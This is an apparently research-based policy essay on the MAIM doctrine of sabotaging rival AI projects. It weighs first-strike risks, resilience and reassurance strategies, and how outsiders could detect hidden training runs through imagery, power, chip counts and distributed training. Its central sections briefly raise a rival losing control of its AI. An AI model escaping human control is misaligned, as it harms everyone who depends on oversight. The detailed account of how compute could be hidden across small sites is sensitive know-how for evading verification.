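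Their answer deals with the parts of the comparison that concern retaliation, but the red line and the warning matter more when a state acts in advance. Under nuclear deterrence, the trigger for a response is an attack on one's own country, which radar and satellites can detect and which nobody could mistake for commercial activity. Under MAIM, the trigger is an activity inside a rival's building. Wildeford and Delaney add that where the world objects to a country acquiring nuclear weapons at all, the red line is building them, and they consider even this clearer and more visible than some forms of AI development.

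Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that the Cold War stayed cold because neither side could launch a first strike and escape destruction, so neither gained from hurrying. He writes that MAIM "inverts" this logic because it makes the first strike a standing part of the arrangement.

### Whether the threat adds a reason to strike early

In March 2025, the month the MAIM proposal appeared, RAND published *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, in which Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) assess what the proposal would mean for the United States and China and warn about first strikes. They argue that no obvious threshold marks the moment to attack and that intelligence on a rival's progress would rarely be reliable enough to justify starting a war. Each side would watch the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia", they write, and the result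 could be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

Arnold describes how such a balance could break down. A government that receives a worrying but unclear report can wait for better information or attack at once. Attacking may look like the safer mistake, because waiting might mean permanent subjugation, while an attack might bring retaliation that the country could survive. A rival that expects to be attacked as soon as it appears close to superintelligence has a reason to attack first. Each side knows the other can reason this way, which adds to the pressure to attack.

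Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs could drive states to early or mistaken attacks. But they argue that any race to superintelligence would create this danger, with or without MAIM. They suggest that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their models. They expect MAIM's recommendations to make such a war less likely.

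They are right that a frightened government that cannot see into its rival's data centres has a motive to strike whether or not anyone has announced a doctrine. But announcing one can still add to the danger, because a government that hears a rival threaten sabotage has a new reason to hide its work, finish sooner and disable the rival's means of attack. Mazarr notes that a side that reached superintelligence before being hit could prevent the attack altogether, which makes speed more valuable. The government making the threat also prepares tools and plans that let it act quickly, and once it has promised to act, waiting for better evidence can look like backing down.

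How much this matters depends on what governments would do without the threat. Hendrycks and Khoja think escalation is unavoidable if states are rational and do not cooperate. Mazarr saw little sign of such thinking in Washington or Beijing when he wrote. American officials assumed that their country was ahead and could stay ahead, while most reports suggested that Chinese experts expected a gradual competition. Wildeford and Delaney add that governments regard training an AI as normal and firing missiles at a data centre as unthinkable. Hendrycks and Khoja expect those norms to change as leaders grasp the stakes, and point out that nuclear deterrence would have sounded absurd in 1930.

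Rules that keep attacks small are an improvement if attacks are coming anyway, but otherwise a doctrine of sabotage could lead governments to see emergencies in developments they would have ignored. The reply therefore rebuts the claim that MAIM creates the danger of acting on poor intelligence, but not the claim that a threat can increase that danger. The second claim is most convincing when a state makes the threat before anyone can tell whether the red line has been crossed, because the rival then faces added pressure with no assurance that restraint would keep it safe.

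### What the rival loses by pressing on

Rehman and colleagues also raised the objection that a state loses as much by halting its project as by suffering sabotage.

Suppose, for illustration, that success is worth 100 to the state and losing its programme is worth 0, whether the state halts it or a rival ruins it. Even if sabotage succeeds nine times in ten, pressing on is worth 10 on average, which is better than halting. The threat deters only if sabotage also brings harm beyond the loss of the programme. If *p* is the chance that sabotage succeeds, *V* is the value of success and *c* is the further harm, pressing on is worth (1 − *p*)*V* − *pc*. With the numbers above, *c* must exceed about 11 for halting to be the better choice.

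The further harm could be wasted money, damage to other businesses in the same data centres or the risk of a wider war. A state may also lose less by halting than Rehman and colleagues suppose. If the red line forbids only a recursion, a state that respects it keeps its data centres and its ordinary AI industry, both of which it could lose to sabotage. But it can count on keeping them only if its rival can tell that it has respected the line. The less the rival can see, the closer the expected loss from halting comes to the loss from sabotage.

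Abecassis reaches a similar conclusion from the limits of sabotage. Developers monitor a model closely during training and can return to an earlier saved version if something goes wrong. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have reached. In the role-playing exercises he has seen about an AI race, the American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other and both continued more slowly, though he admits that this is a small sample. Mazarr doubts that either country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets on the other's territory without nuclear weapons.

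Hendrycks and Khoja consider data centres and the supply of advanced chips far more fragile than this. Abecassis accepts that a cautious government might give up a project that seemed likely to fail, even if the potential gain appeared to justify the gamble, but he expects threats of delay to be insufficient when the prize is world dominance. The threatening state would then have to add punishment, such as attacks on assets unrelated to AI, which strategists often consider more likely to escalate than denial.

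### An earlier line

Arnold proposes watching more indicators and agreeing on clear thresholds. Abecassis would base the red line on what a state needs to build AI systems, such as advanced chip manufacturing and compute concentrated in data centres, rather than on what those systems do. Such a regime would try to prevent the development of advanced AI altogether instead of policing it at the last moment.

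This line does better on the three conditions that a recursion fails. A state cannot train a frontier model without a large amount of hardware, so it would have to cross the line early, leaving others more time to respond. Other states can look for and count chip factories and large data centres. They can also express the limit as a number, which is easier to communicate than "fully autonomous".

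Abecassis acknowledges that a limit on concentrated compute would delay some of the benefits of advanced AI. It would have to restrain companies that want to serve more customers as well as laboratories that want to automate their research, because the same compute can be used for either purpose. Governments would be giving up immediate benefits to avoid a danger that many of them doubt. A threat to risk war over a half-built data centre may also be less credible than a threat to do so over a recursion in progress. The limit would need frequent revision, because the better algorithms that Arnold worries about would let developers do more with the permitted hardware.

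Hendrycks and Khoja agree that states could adopt earlier red lines with wider safety margins, but they expect inspection and the threat of sabotage to come first and make those lines enforceable. Abecassis, by contrast, wants states to have a red line they can watch before they threaten anyone. He leaves open why governments have restricted chip exports but have not already used threats or sabotage to stop AI progress.

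### What Delaney's estimate measures

Delaney counts the lack of a clear red line as a reason to doubt that China would act, but he still estimates an overall chance of about 25 per cent that threats or attacks will slow AI development by at least six months.

Even without a working bargain, attacks based on poor information could cause a delay of that length if they damaged enough equipment, whether or not the victim learned which activity had provoked them. The critics' objections apply more directly to a lasting standoff, in which each side holds back for years because it trusts that the other is doing the same. Delaney treats whether such a standoff would last as a separate question and gives no figure for it. He thinks the answer depends crucially on verification, because a state that cannot confirm its rival's restraint will feel pressure to break out first.

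## The case for protection and reassurance instead of threats

Several analysts, many of them at RAND, think a government should make itself hard to cripple and give its rival less to fear, rather than rely on sabotage for its country's security. It could then tolerate some uncertainty about its rival's progress.

### Riding out a rival's advance

Under Mazarr's proposal, Resilient Equilibrium, the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and could cooperate against dangers both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. He admits the two governments trust each other too little for promises to be enough. He therefore wants Washington to learn as much as it can about foreign AI programmes and keep investing so that it never falls decisively behind.

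The most important part of his plan is resilience. The US government would disperse, harden and partly hide the AI industry, and prepare the rest of society to keep working through cyberattacks and other disruption. It would also preserve many ways to retaliate, so that no attacker could expect to escape punishment.

Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose something similar in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to develop defences against the new weapons that a rival's AI might produce. Their plan is meant to avoid disaster whatever course the AI race takes, rather than to win the race or slow it down. In RAND's podcast interview *AGI Rideout* (2026), Frelinger says the race is dangerous partly because governments act on expectations about the future, which leaves a lot of room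 for misunderstanding.

Neither proposal requires a government to identify when a rival's research becomes an intelligence recursion. Under MAIM, a government that misjudges this may attack a harmless data centre. Under the Rideout strategy, a government that overestimates its rival will only have paid for defences it did not need, but one that underestimates its rival may build them too late, which could be very serious.

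Both proposals still depend on good intelligence, because nobody can build a defence against an unknown weapon. An anonymous blog post, *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), objects that Frelinger and Mueller doubt that outsiders can tell when a rival is close to AGI, yet expect them to spot dangerous uses of AI in time to respond. The objection is stronger for cyberweapons, which are only software and may give no warning, than for new missiles, which have to pass through factories and test ranges where satellites may see them.

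The same post objects that if AI improves itself fast enough, surviving the transition may only postpone defeat. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through "a thousand incremental steps" and to reach some fields long before others. He also expects years to pass before many discoveries become useful products or weapons, though he accepts that a single dramatic threshold would change his assessment. His argument is more persuasive for manufactured weapons than for software, which a developer can use almost at once.

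### Whether AI would end nuclear vulnerability

A government can tolerate a rival's progress only if losing the race would not leave it defenceless. The political scientist James Fearon argues that a nuclear power that lost the race would still be safe from conquest. His essay appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025).

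Nuclear weapons allow a state to destroy its enemy's cities without first defeating the enemy's army. North Korea has about 2 per cent of China's population and 7 per cent of America's, but Fearon considers it quite secure against invasion because it has nuclear weapons. AI would change this only if it let its owner destroy nearly all of an enemy's nuclear weapons at once, or stop nearly all of them from reaching their targets.

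To disarm an enemy, an attacker would have to find and hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stockpiles at about the same time. Nobody could rehearse the thousands of steps together, so Fearon doubts that even a superintelligence could reliably estimate the chance of success. The defender could make the task harder by using decoys or by tossing coins to choose between plans. Missile defence faces similar difficulties, and a state that could not get its missiles through might smuggle in a bomb, as criminals smuggle drugs.

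If Fearon is right, a government needs to know little about its rival's AI and should concentrate on making sure its own nuclear forces would survive an attack. Its rival should find this less threatening than preparations for sabotage, though some countermeasures, such as hiding warheads near the rival's cities, would alarm the rival if it learned of them. Fearon warns that efforts to restore a weakened deterrent could be costly and dangerous.

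Others think AI could overcome these obstacles. Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that a large lead in AI could weaken the near-certainty of retaliation. OpenAI supposes, without forecasting it, that AI makes research on undersea sensing ten times faster by 2030. A decade would then bring a century's worth of progress, and the newest American missile submarines could be out of date before the last of them entered service. Fearon relays a suggestion that submarines could hide in large lakes, out of reach of an enemy's submarine hunters. But a navy would need time to arrange that, so his case depends partly on defenders adapting as fast as attackers improve.

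Fearon's argument is a good reason not to go to war over the balance of power, but it also leaves out a large part of the case for sabotage. Hendrycks and his co-authors also fear that a rival could lose control of its AI, and a nuclear arsenal offers little protection against an AI that nobody controls. Fearon says he has no considered view on AI that acts on its own.

In the same collection, Mueller argues that what leaders believe about AI matters more for peace than how fast it is really advancing. A leader who thinks a rival will soon be safe from nuclear retaliation may attack even if Fearon is right. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes policy exercises in which players debated how American security might suffer if China reached AGI before an American company. How much they thought the first country would gain affected how seriously they considered responses that might help American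 AI but make a crisis with China more dangerous. Mueller therefore advises the leading country not to exaggerate what AGI could do for its armed forces. He doubts that Washington has much influence over such beliefs, because AI companies get more attention and want to attract investors.

### Making the uncertain period shorter

Sarah Kreps, whose essay is in the same collection, thinks the greatest danger lies in the years before AGI arrives, when governments know that something important is coming but cannot tell how close their rivals are. She compares this period to the years from 1945 to 1962, when Washington and Moscow were deeply uncertain about each other and went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. In her view, faster progress would be safer if rivals could follow it, because they would spend less time guessing.

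Kreps's proposal requires more observation than the others. She assumes that governments can see how well a rival's models score on tests and roughly how much computing power went into training them, but can't see the models themselves. Much of this information would have to come from the developers. If they supplied it honestly, it would probably reassure a rival more than any promise. Kreps also hopes that governments will eventually use AGI to predict how an adversary would react to a blockade or sanctions, and so avoid misreading each other.

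Kreps acknowledges that a country which reveals its progress may lose ground to one that keeps quiet, and that China might see an advantage in secrecy. In another essay in the collection, Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, objects to the speed itself, arguing that competition already leads companies to cut corners on safety. They used to hold some finished models back for many months before release, but outside testers now often get only days or weeks. The three leading companies' policies also allow them to relax their safeguards if competitors do.

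Openness would reduce uncertainty however fast AI progresses. Faster progress shortens the uncertain period but also leaves rivals less time to interpret what they see. When Kreps wrote, she expected AGI to take another 15 to 30 years, so speeding it up might have removed a decade or more of uncertainty. If superintelligence could arrive within a year or two, as some researchers now think, the uncertain period can't be shortened much, and only openness would help.

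### Three ways to avert an attack

In his essay, Mueller describes three ways a country that leads in AI could keep rivals from attacking its projects: protecting the projects, threatening to retaliate, and reassuring the rivals.

A country can protect its projects with air defences, stronger buildings, better computer security or spare capacity elsewhere, or by concealing or disguising them. It doesn't need to know how advanced its rival's AI is, though it must judge how the rival might attack. Most of the cost comes at the start, and an attacker can look for whatever the defender has left unprotected. Protection also discourages attacks less when they are cheap. A government may hesitate to launch an invasion with a one in ten chance of success, but it can keep attempting a cyberattack with the same odds. Mueller counts attacks on the rival's means of attack as part of this approach, though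 he warns that these could lead to a major war.

A threat to retaliate may cost less than protecting everything, but the threatening state has to know who attacked it. It probably also has to threaten more than equal damage to the rival's AI industry. Mueller compares a country that is losing the race to a chess player who would gladly trade a rook for the opponent's queen. Nuclear weapons may deter a large missile attack, but few governments would believe a threat to use them over a small act of sabotage.

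Reassurance makes peace more attractive. Mueller recalls that Japan's leaders went to war in 1941 out of strategic desperation, and thinks Chinese leaders might feel similarly desperate if they expected a decisive defeat in AI. The United States could offer joint research, share technology or be more open about its plans. He thinks such offers work best when their benefits last as long as the other side behaves well. But suspicious governments notice whatever confirms their suspicions, and they trust actions more than words.

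A promise not to sabotage is hard to rely on. The simplest model in RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* is a Prisoner's Dilemma that the United States and China play once. Their economies grow fastest if both cooperate, but each does better by choosing sabotage, whatever the other does, so both choose it. If they expect to meet again, each can punish a broken promise by withdrawing its own, which gives both a reason to keep their word. To punish sabotage, a government has to notice it and work out who was responsible. That can be very difficult, but much of the evidence will be in its own data centres, where it can install whatever monitoring it likes. Mueller thinks better attribution is desirable whichever approach a country chooses.

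Wildeford and Delaney sketch a harsher alternative that combines protection with threats and leaves out reassurance. The United States would fortify its AI projects, make it hard for rivals to judge how advanced those projects are, and commit in advance to massive retaliation against any attack. This would keep a decisive American victory possible. They call the strategy risky, but not obviously riskier than mutual threats of sabotage without clear red lines.

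Washington could carry out this plan without seeing inside China's data centres, but it would have to identify an attacker with great confidence, which Wildeford and Delaney themselves expect advanced AI to make harder. The plan would also give China more reason to be afraid than any other discussed here, because China would see a rival hiding its progress and preparing for war while keeping open the option of dominance. If China believed the threat, it might not dare to attack, but it would have a strong reason to speed up its own project and hide it too.

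### How protection looks to a rival

Mazarr's plan has a milder version of the same problem. He wants the United States to learn as much as possible about other countries' AI while hiding parts of its own. If China did the same, each country's secrecy would defeat the other's intelligence gathering, and neither could easily confirm that the other was showing restraint.

Mueller points out that most protective measures, such as reinforced roofs, do little to help a country attack anyone. But a government that expects the first superintelligence to give its builder dominance will regard a rival's AI project as a weapon under construction, and anything that shields the project as part of the threat. Whether protection looks defensive therefore depends on whether the government holds that belief, which Fearon disputes.

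How much new fortifications should alarm a rival also depends on how common they are. Suppose, with invented figures, that a government puts the chance that its rival is preparing a recursion at 20 per cent, and expects a rival that is doing so to fortify its data centres nine times out of ten. Seeing new fortifications should raise the estimate to only about 27 per cent if harmless projects fortify theirs six times out of ten, but to about 69 per cent if they do so one time in ten. Security that every company adopts routinely is therefore less alarming than a sudden effort at one site.

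But even routine protection takes options away from the rival. A government considering sabotage has its best chance before the defences are finished, so the most dangerous period may be while they are being built. Mueller accepts that no country can maximise both protection and reassurance, since one way to reassure a rival is to remain vulnerable to it.

Supporters of MAIM would keep AI projects vulnerable to sabotage, since they expect a race to tempt frightened governments to attack whether or not sabotage is threatened. They think a race between secret, fortified projects makes panic likely, because each government has to guess what the other is doing and expects to lose its chance to stop it.

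RAND exercises from 2025 give this reply some support. *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise* describes six sessions in which participants played senior American officials who learn that China has a powerful AI for finding and repairing software flaws. American spies begin to lose their access to Chinese networks. Cyberattacks then hit the United States and Taiwan, and nobody can be sure who launched them. The players felt they had little information, but many argued for sabotaging the Chinese system or using their remaining access before it disappeared, and several spoke of having to "use it or lose it".

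China's first move in the exercise is defensive, but it still leaves the American players feeling that time is running out. The cyberattacks that follow would alarm any government, so the exercise cannot show how much of the players' reaction came from losing access. It also does not show that an earlier threat of sabotage would have kept them calm. They wanted to act because they could not see what China was doing, and a government trying to enforce MAIM's red line could be in the same position.

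The exercise is better evidence for openness than for vulnerability. A country could defend its data centres well and still disclose where they are and roughly what they do. Deliberate vulnerability would also be hard to arrange because, as Mueller notes, the American AI industry is large, has many duplicate parts and is mostly privately owned. A rival that could no longer attack the declared sites would have to rely more on the disclosures, which would reassure it only if it was confident that no large project existed elsewhere.

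## Whether a large AI project can be found from outside

A government's ability to search for hidden AI projects depends on how big those projects have to be. The computation in a training run largely determines how many chips it needs, and the chips determine how much electricity and cooling the site must have.

### From calculation to electricity

Suppose a training run uses 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about as much as the largest publicly estimated runs of 2025, and lasts 100 days. Suppose also that each chip can do 10¹⁵ operations per second, roughly the rated speed of Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip that analysts use as a unit for comparing others. The chips are assumed to reach 40 per cent of that speed, because they spend much of their time waiting for data, and to draw 1.4 kilowatts each, including their share of the power for cooling.

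One such chip does about 3.5 × 10²¹ operations in 100 days, so the run needs about 145,000 chips. They draw about 200 megawatts (MW), as much as at least 150,000 American homes. The power assumption is close to the estimate in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) that 100,000 H100s draw about 150 MW with servers and network equipment, or 1.5 kilowatts each. By that estimate, the chips alone draw about 70 MW.

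A developer willing to wait needs fewer chips, and one with several sites can divide them.

| How the developer arranges the run | Chips at each site | Power at each site |
|---|---|---|
| One site, 100 days | 145,000 | 200 MW |
| One site, 300 days | 48,000 | 68 MW |
| Twenty sites, 100 days | 7,200 | 10 MW |
| Twenty sites, 300 days | 2,400 | 3.4 MW |

The rows for twenty sites assume that distant sites can train one model together without wasting any effort, which is optimistic.

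Some existing data centres could do this run. *Google Omaha*, an entry in a database kept by the nonprofit research institute Epoch AI, puts that Nebraska site at 199,000 H100-equivalents in September 2026, with 237 MW for its computing equipment. If Google used the whole site for training, it could finish the run in under three months. Other sites are much larger. According to GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026), the database concentrates on centres of about a gigawatt (1,000 MW), five times the power in the example.

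Future training runs may need much more power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, which announced the database, projected that if trends held, the largest run two years later could use about 2.5 million H100s. These would draw 3.5 gigawatts at 1.4 kilowatts each.

A national project could afford such a run. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* calculates that the Manhattan Project's peak share of the American economy would be about $122 billion a year today. At the typical cost Epoch gives, $30 billion per gigawatt including chips, this would buy about four gigawatts of data centres a year. A rich state that built only 68 MW would therefore give up a great deal of computing, perhaps for secrecy.

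### What analysts can learn from images

According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, three features visible from above help to distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory: large cooling units on the roof or beside the building, rows of backup generators, and a substation that connects the site to the grid.

Epoch AI's analysts estimate a site's capacity mainly from its cooling, since chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat. They identify the type of cooling unit, count the units and measure their fans. From these measurements, they estimate how much heat the units can remove, using a statistical model built from the specifications of hundreds of products. They then subtract an allowance for heat from other equipment to get the power available for computing. At one building in Omaha, they counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and calculated a capacity of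 210.5 MW, almost exactly what a permit document implied.

When the analysts had another figure for comparison, the model's estimates were between 77 and 118 per cent of it. They think about 80 per cent of their power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so when the estimate is 200 MW, the true value is usually between 140 and 280 MW. The model may be less accurate for unfamiliar designs, partly because the analysts adjusted it to fit some of the same figures they compared it with. They once mistook the condensers on a Microsoft building for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW, which is impossible for a building of that size.

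Such an error matters little to a government that only wants to know whether a site could host a frontier training run. Estimating computing capacity from power is less certain, because newer chips do more with the same electricity and the analysts often have to infer which chips the site uses.

Measuring a known site is also easier than finding an unknown one. Epoch AI usually learns of a data centre from the news, company announcements or other databases, then looks for it in images. Its analysts found Amazon's sites in Madison County, Mississippi, after the New York Times reported them. On 3 December 2026 the database covered an estimated 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 per cent interval from 30 to 79 per cent. Public research still cannot account for all the world's AI chips, though most of the remainder is probably not hidden, since the analysts concentrate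 on the largest sites and acknowledge that many below 100 MW are missing.

A computer program can search for sites that nobody has reported. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes a program by Joshua Clymer that looks for data centres in satellite images. It recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its test sample but missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5 to 3.2 MW.

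Cooling explains much of the difference. A 10 MW site needs cooling towers or large chillers, which look out of place on a building of about 2,000 square metres. Only 3 per cent of American commercial buildings smaller than about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43 per cent of larger ones. A 1 MW site uses air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels, and a 0.1 MW site fits inside a shipping container.

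Koopmanschap and Barten therefore treat 10 MW, or about 10,000 H100-equivalents, as the size below which detection becomes much harder. They caution that this rests on one piece of open research and that intelligence agencies may do better. The test also involved data centres that nobody had tried to hide. On this evidence, an analyst would probably recognise an undisguised 68 MW site and might recognise each of twenty 10 MW sites, but would probably miss 3.4 MW sites.

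Thermal images can show whether a site is running. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest looking for buildings that stay at nearly the same temperature all day because their chips run constantly. The satellite company SatVu (2025) published a thermal image of a bitcoin-mining site in Texas detailed enough to show heat from the cooling systems and substations. SynMax's *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures* describes a drone survey of a 50 MW unit that was due to start in October 2025. The cooling equipment was installed but cold, so SynMax concluded that the unit was not yet operating.

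Both companies sell this kind of monitoring, so independent tests would be better evidence. SynMax's survey also depended on flying close to the building, which a rival state would not permit. Bitcoin mines give off steady heat too, and Scher and Thiergart doubt that satellites can distinguish AI data centres from other data centres.

### Construction, permits and power

A large data centre is visible from outside long before it starts operating. Free satellite images show when builders clear the land and put on roofs, and more detailed commercial images show when cooling equipment arrives. GlobeSt reports that the sites in Epoch AI's database took or will take between just over a year and about 3.6 years to go from construction to operation. A rival that notices the construction would therefore usually have at least a year to investigate, negotiate or prepare a response.

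That warning applies to the building rather than the training run. Once a data centre is open, its operator can start a dangerous project without any new construction. A state could also convert an existing factory that already has a large power supply. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) mentions aluminium smelters and desalination plants, which need similar amounts of power to large data centres. It suggests that inspectors might have to visit every smelter to rule this out, but a government watching from outside cannot send inspectors.

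Outsiders can sometimes detect the construction of a data centre even when its operation is hard to detect. Teague and colleagues studied underwater data centres, which some people had suggested as a way to evade an AI treaty. They found that satellites would probably not detect the heat from such a site except in shallow, calm water. But a state would need pressure vessels from specialised shipyards and power cables laid by one of perhaps 20 to 30 suitable ships, and outsiders could watch those shipyards and ships. They consider a disguised or underground site on land a more likely way to hide computing.

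In the United States, public records provide many of the details missing from the images. Developers normally need an air-quality permit for backup generators, and the application may include blueprints, the number of buildings and the owner's name. Epoch AI's analysts had six sources for the power capacity of OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, with figures ranging from 139 to 190 MW per building. They settled on 147 MW, at which a building and a half could power the 200 MW run.

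American analysts have less evidence to work with in China. Epoch AI points out that access to permits varies greatly around the world, and that Chinese substations are often inside buildings. Other public information is still useful. The *China AI Infrastructure Surge Report* (2025), by the American business-intelligence company Strider, identifies 856 organisations involved in building China's AI data centres and projects a total computing capacity well above official targets. The report is evidence that outsiders can learn a good deal about the industry as a whole, and that they should not rely on Beijing's announced plans.

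A project can avoid publicity more easily than it can avoid using electricity. Scher and colleagues note that the transmission lines serving smelters and desalination plants are visible even in public satellite images, and they doubt that any large data centre currently gets its power through buried lines. But a line shows only that a site can draw a lot of power, so to learn how much it draws, a government needs the utility's records or its own measurements. Wasil and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, suggest obtaining grid data through espionage or using devices that measure activity on the grid.

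AI chips in constant use draw a large, steady supply of electricity, whereas demand in most commercial buildings rises and falls over the day. But cryptocurrency mines, telephone exchanges, cold stores and some factories also have steady demand. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an official count of 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States, some of them drawing up to 500 MW. They also cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 MW, which is probably too low. A government can therefore use grid records to list places to investigate, but the list gets much longer when it is looking for smaller projects.

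### Counting the chips

A government can also look for the chips. Nearly all advanced AI chips depend on a few companies, including the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC and three makers of the specialised memory the chips need. Outsiders can estimate how many chips these companies produced, subtract those whose owners they know, and treat the remainder as the most that a hidden project could have.

This remainder is still large. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.1 million to China without naming the owners, and about 3.4 million to smaller companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further work to trace many of these, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for, or about seven times what the example run needs.

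Smuggling makes the count for China especially uncertain. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into the country by the end of 2025, despite American export controls. This would be about a third of China's total computing power. The estimate combines two methods, one based on evidence about chips that left legitimate supply chains and the other on evidence about Chinese dealers who sold them. They gave fairly similar medians of 530,000 and 700,000.

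The 90 per cent interval runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents, mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes unnoticed. Epoch AI's researchers assumed that journalists and investigators had discovered between 10 and 80 per cent of it. The interval is about 1.3 million H100-equivalents wide, enough for nine of the example runs. An American analyst who accepted the estimate would know that China had more chips than trade records suggest, but could not use it to rule out a hidden cluster of 145,000.

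One case alone was almost that large. American prosecutors have accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting servers worth $2.5 billion, which Epoch AI converts into about 141,000 H100-equivalents. In the indictment, the prosecutors explicitly claim only that $510 million worth reached China. The case became public after the alleged diversion, and Epoch AI notes that it is easier to discover past smuggling than to stop a shipment.

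Reports from the Chinese grey market suggest that many smuggled chips went to separate buyers. One dealer described typical orders of 200 to 300 chips, and another described an order of 2,000. Such scattered chips do not amount to a secret superintelligence project, though a government might be able to gather some of them later. Chip counts therefore give only a rough upper limit on what a state could do in secret.

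The limit also depends on which government is counting. The US government can demand sales records from Nvidia and other American companies but not from Huawei, so its count becomes less reliable as China makes more of its own chips. The Chinese government cannot demand Nvidia's records, but it can learn much about American data centres from company reports and permits.

### Staff and suppliers

Large clusters need people to keep them running. Teague and colleagues cite Meta's training run for a model with 405 billion weights, which used 16,384 H100s and was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. Technicians often have to unplug and reconnect a part or clean dust from a cable. If interruptions rose in proportion to the number of chips, a run on 145,000 H100s would be interrupted about every 20 minutes.

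These technicians, along with the builders, researchers and equipment suppliers, could reveal a project to a foreign intelligence service. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) suggests monitoring purchases of data-centre equipment and using satellite images. Human sources may also know what a building is for, which an image of its roof cannot show.

A smaller site needs fewer people and suppliers, so there are fewer chances for information to leak. It is hard to estimate from public evidence how well intelligence services would detect such a project. A single well-placed source could expose a project that satellites had missed, but a government cannot count on having one.

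### Estimates for a project built in secret

The evidence on data centres built in the open probably makes detection look easier than it would be for a secret one. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could fully rule out a deliberately hidden site of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the larger one would be difficult to hide. The example run on one site for 300 days uses 48,000 chips, which is within this range. Koopmanschap and Barten do not estimate the probability of finding such a site, and Scher and Thiergart likewise rate each method's feasibility but do not estimate its chance of success.

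Plan A is a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which the United States and China agree to limit AI. *Introducing Plan A*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports the group's estimate that in this scenario the two governments could track down 98.5 per cent of existing chips. The remaining 1.5 per cent could still be useful. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate implies a world stock of about 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so 1.5 per cent would be about 330,000, more than twice the number in the example.

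A reader commenting on *Additional research for Plan A* quotes another of the group's estimates. The group estimates that if China began a well-run effort to divert chips a year before the agreement, it could acquire between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing (an 80 per cent interval) without giving Washington unambiguous evidence. Based on the stock at the end of 2025, that would be about 22,000 to 310,000 H100-equivalents. The example run would take almost two years with the smaller amount and less than seven weeks with the larger.

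These figures are the judgements of a group that has a particular plan in mind and acknowledges substantial uncertainty about covert projects. The group also assumes that Washington carries out the plan's policies competently, with auditors and access to company records. A government that had to find the chips without an agreement would probably do worse. But "unambiguous evidence" is a high standard, and a government might threaten or sabotage a project on suspicion.

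### Training across distant sites

Spreading a training run over many sites makes each site smaller, but in ordinary pre-training the sites would have to pool their corrections to the model's weights after every batch. For a model with a trillion weights, a full set of corrections might take up two terabytes, and a connection carrying 100 gigabits per second would take 160 seconds to send it. If the chips took ten seconds to process each batch, they would spend most of their time waiting.

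Researchers reduce the waiting by letting each site work alone for longer. In DiLoCo, a method developed at Google DeepMind, each site trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of batches before the sites combine their results. If the sites in this example exchanged corrections only once every 500 batches, the transfer would add about 3 per cent to the training time. But the copies diverge between exchanges, so the final model may be slightly worse or need more training. Researchers can also compress what the sites send.

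Large companies already train models across several sites. Google trained its Gemini 2.5 models, released in 2025, on chips in multiple data centres, but did not publish the models' size or how much efficiency it lost by splitting the training. Google had its own fast connections and no need to hide the sites, so its experience is not directly comparable with that of a secret project using ordinary links.

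Better figures are available for training runs over the public internet, but these runs are far smaller. The start-up Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, across three continents in late 2024. The company reported that the chips spent 83 per cent of the time computing, or 96 per cent when all the sites were in the United States. In 2025 it used distant sites for the reinforcement learning of INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion weights. Reinforcement learning suits this arrangement because it requires less coordination between chips.

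In 2026 Covenant-72B's developers described the largest pre-training run yet by volunteers over the internet. The model has 72 billion weights and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. They reported that it performed about as well as models trained in one place with similar amounts of compute. At six operations per weight per token, the run took about 5 × 10²³ FLOP, a thousandth of the example run.

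The loss of efficiency in these projects would not stop a state. If chips spread over twenty sites did useful work only 83 per cent as often as chips in one place, the project would need about 174,000 chips instead of 145,000, and each site would draw about 12 MW instead of 10. It is less certain that the methods would work as well on a run a thousand times larger. A government with its own fibre network would have faster links than the volunteers had, but it would also have to keep far more chips working together.

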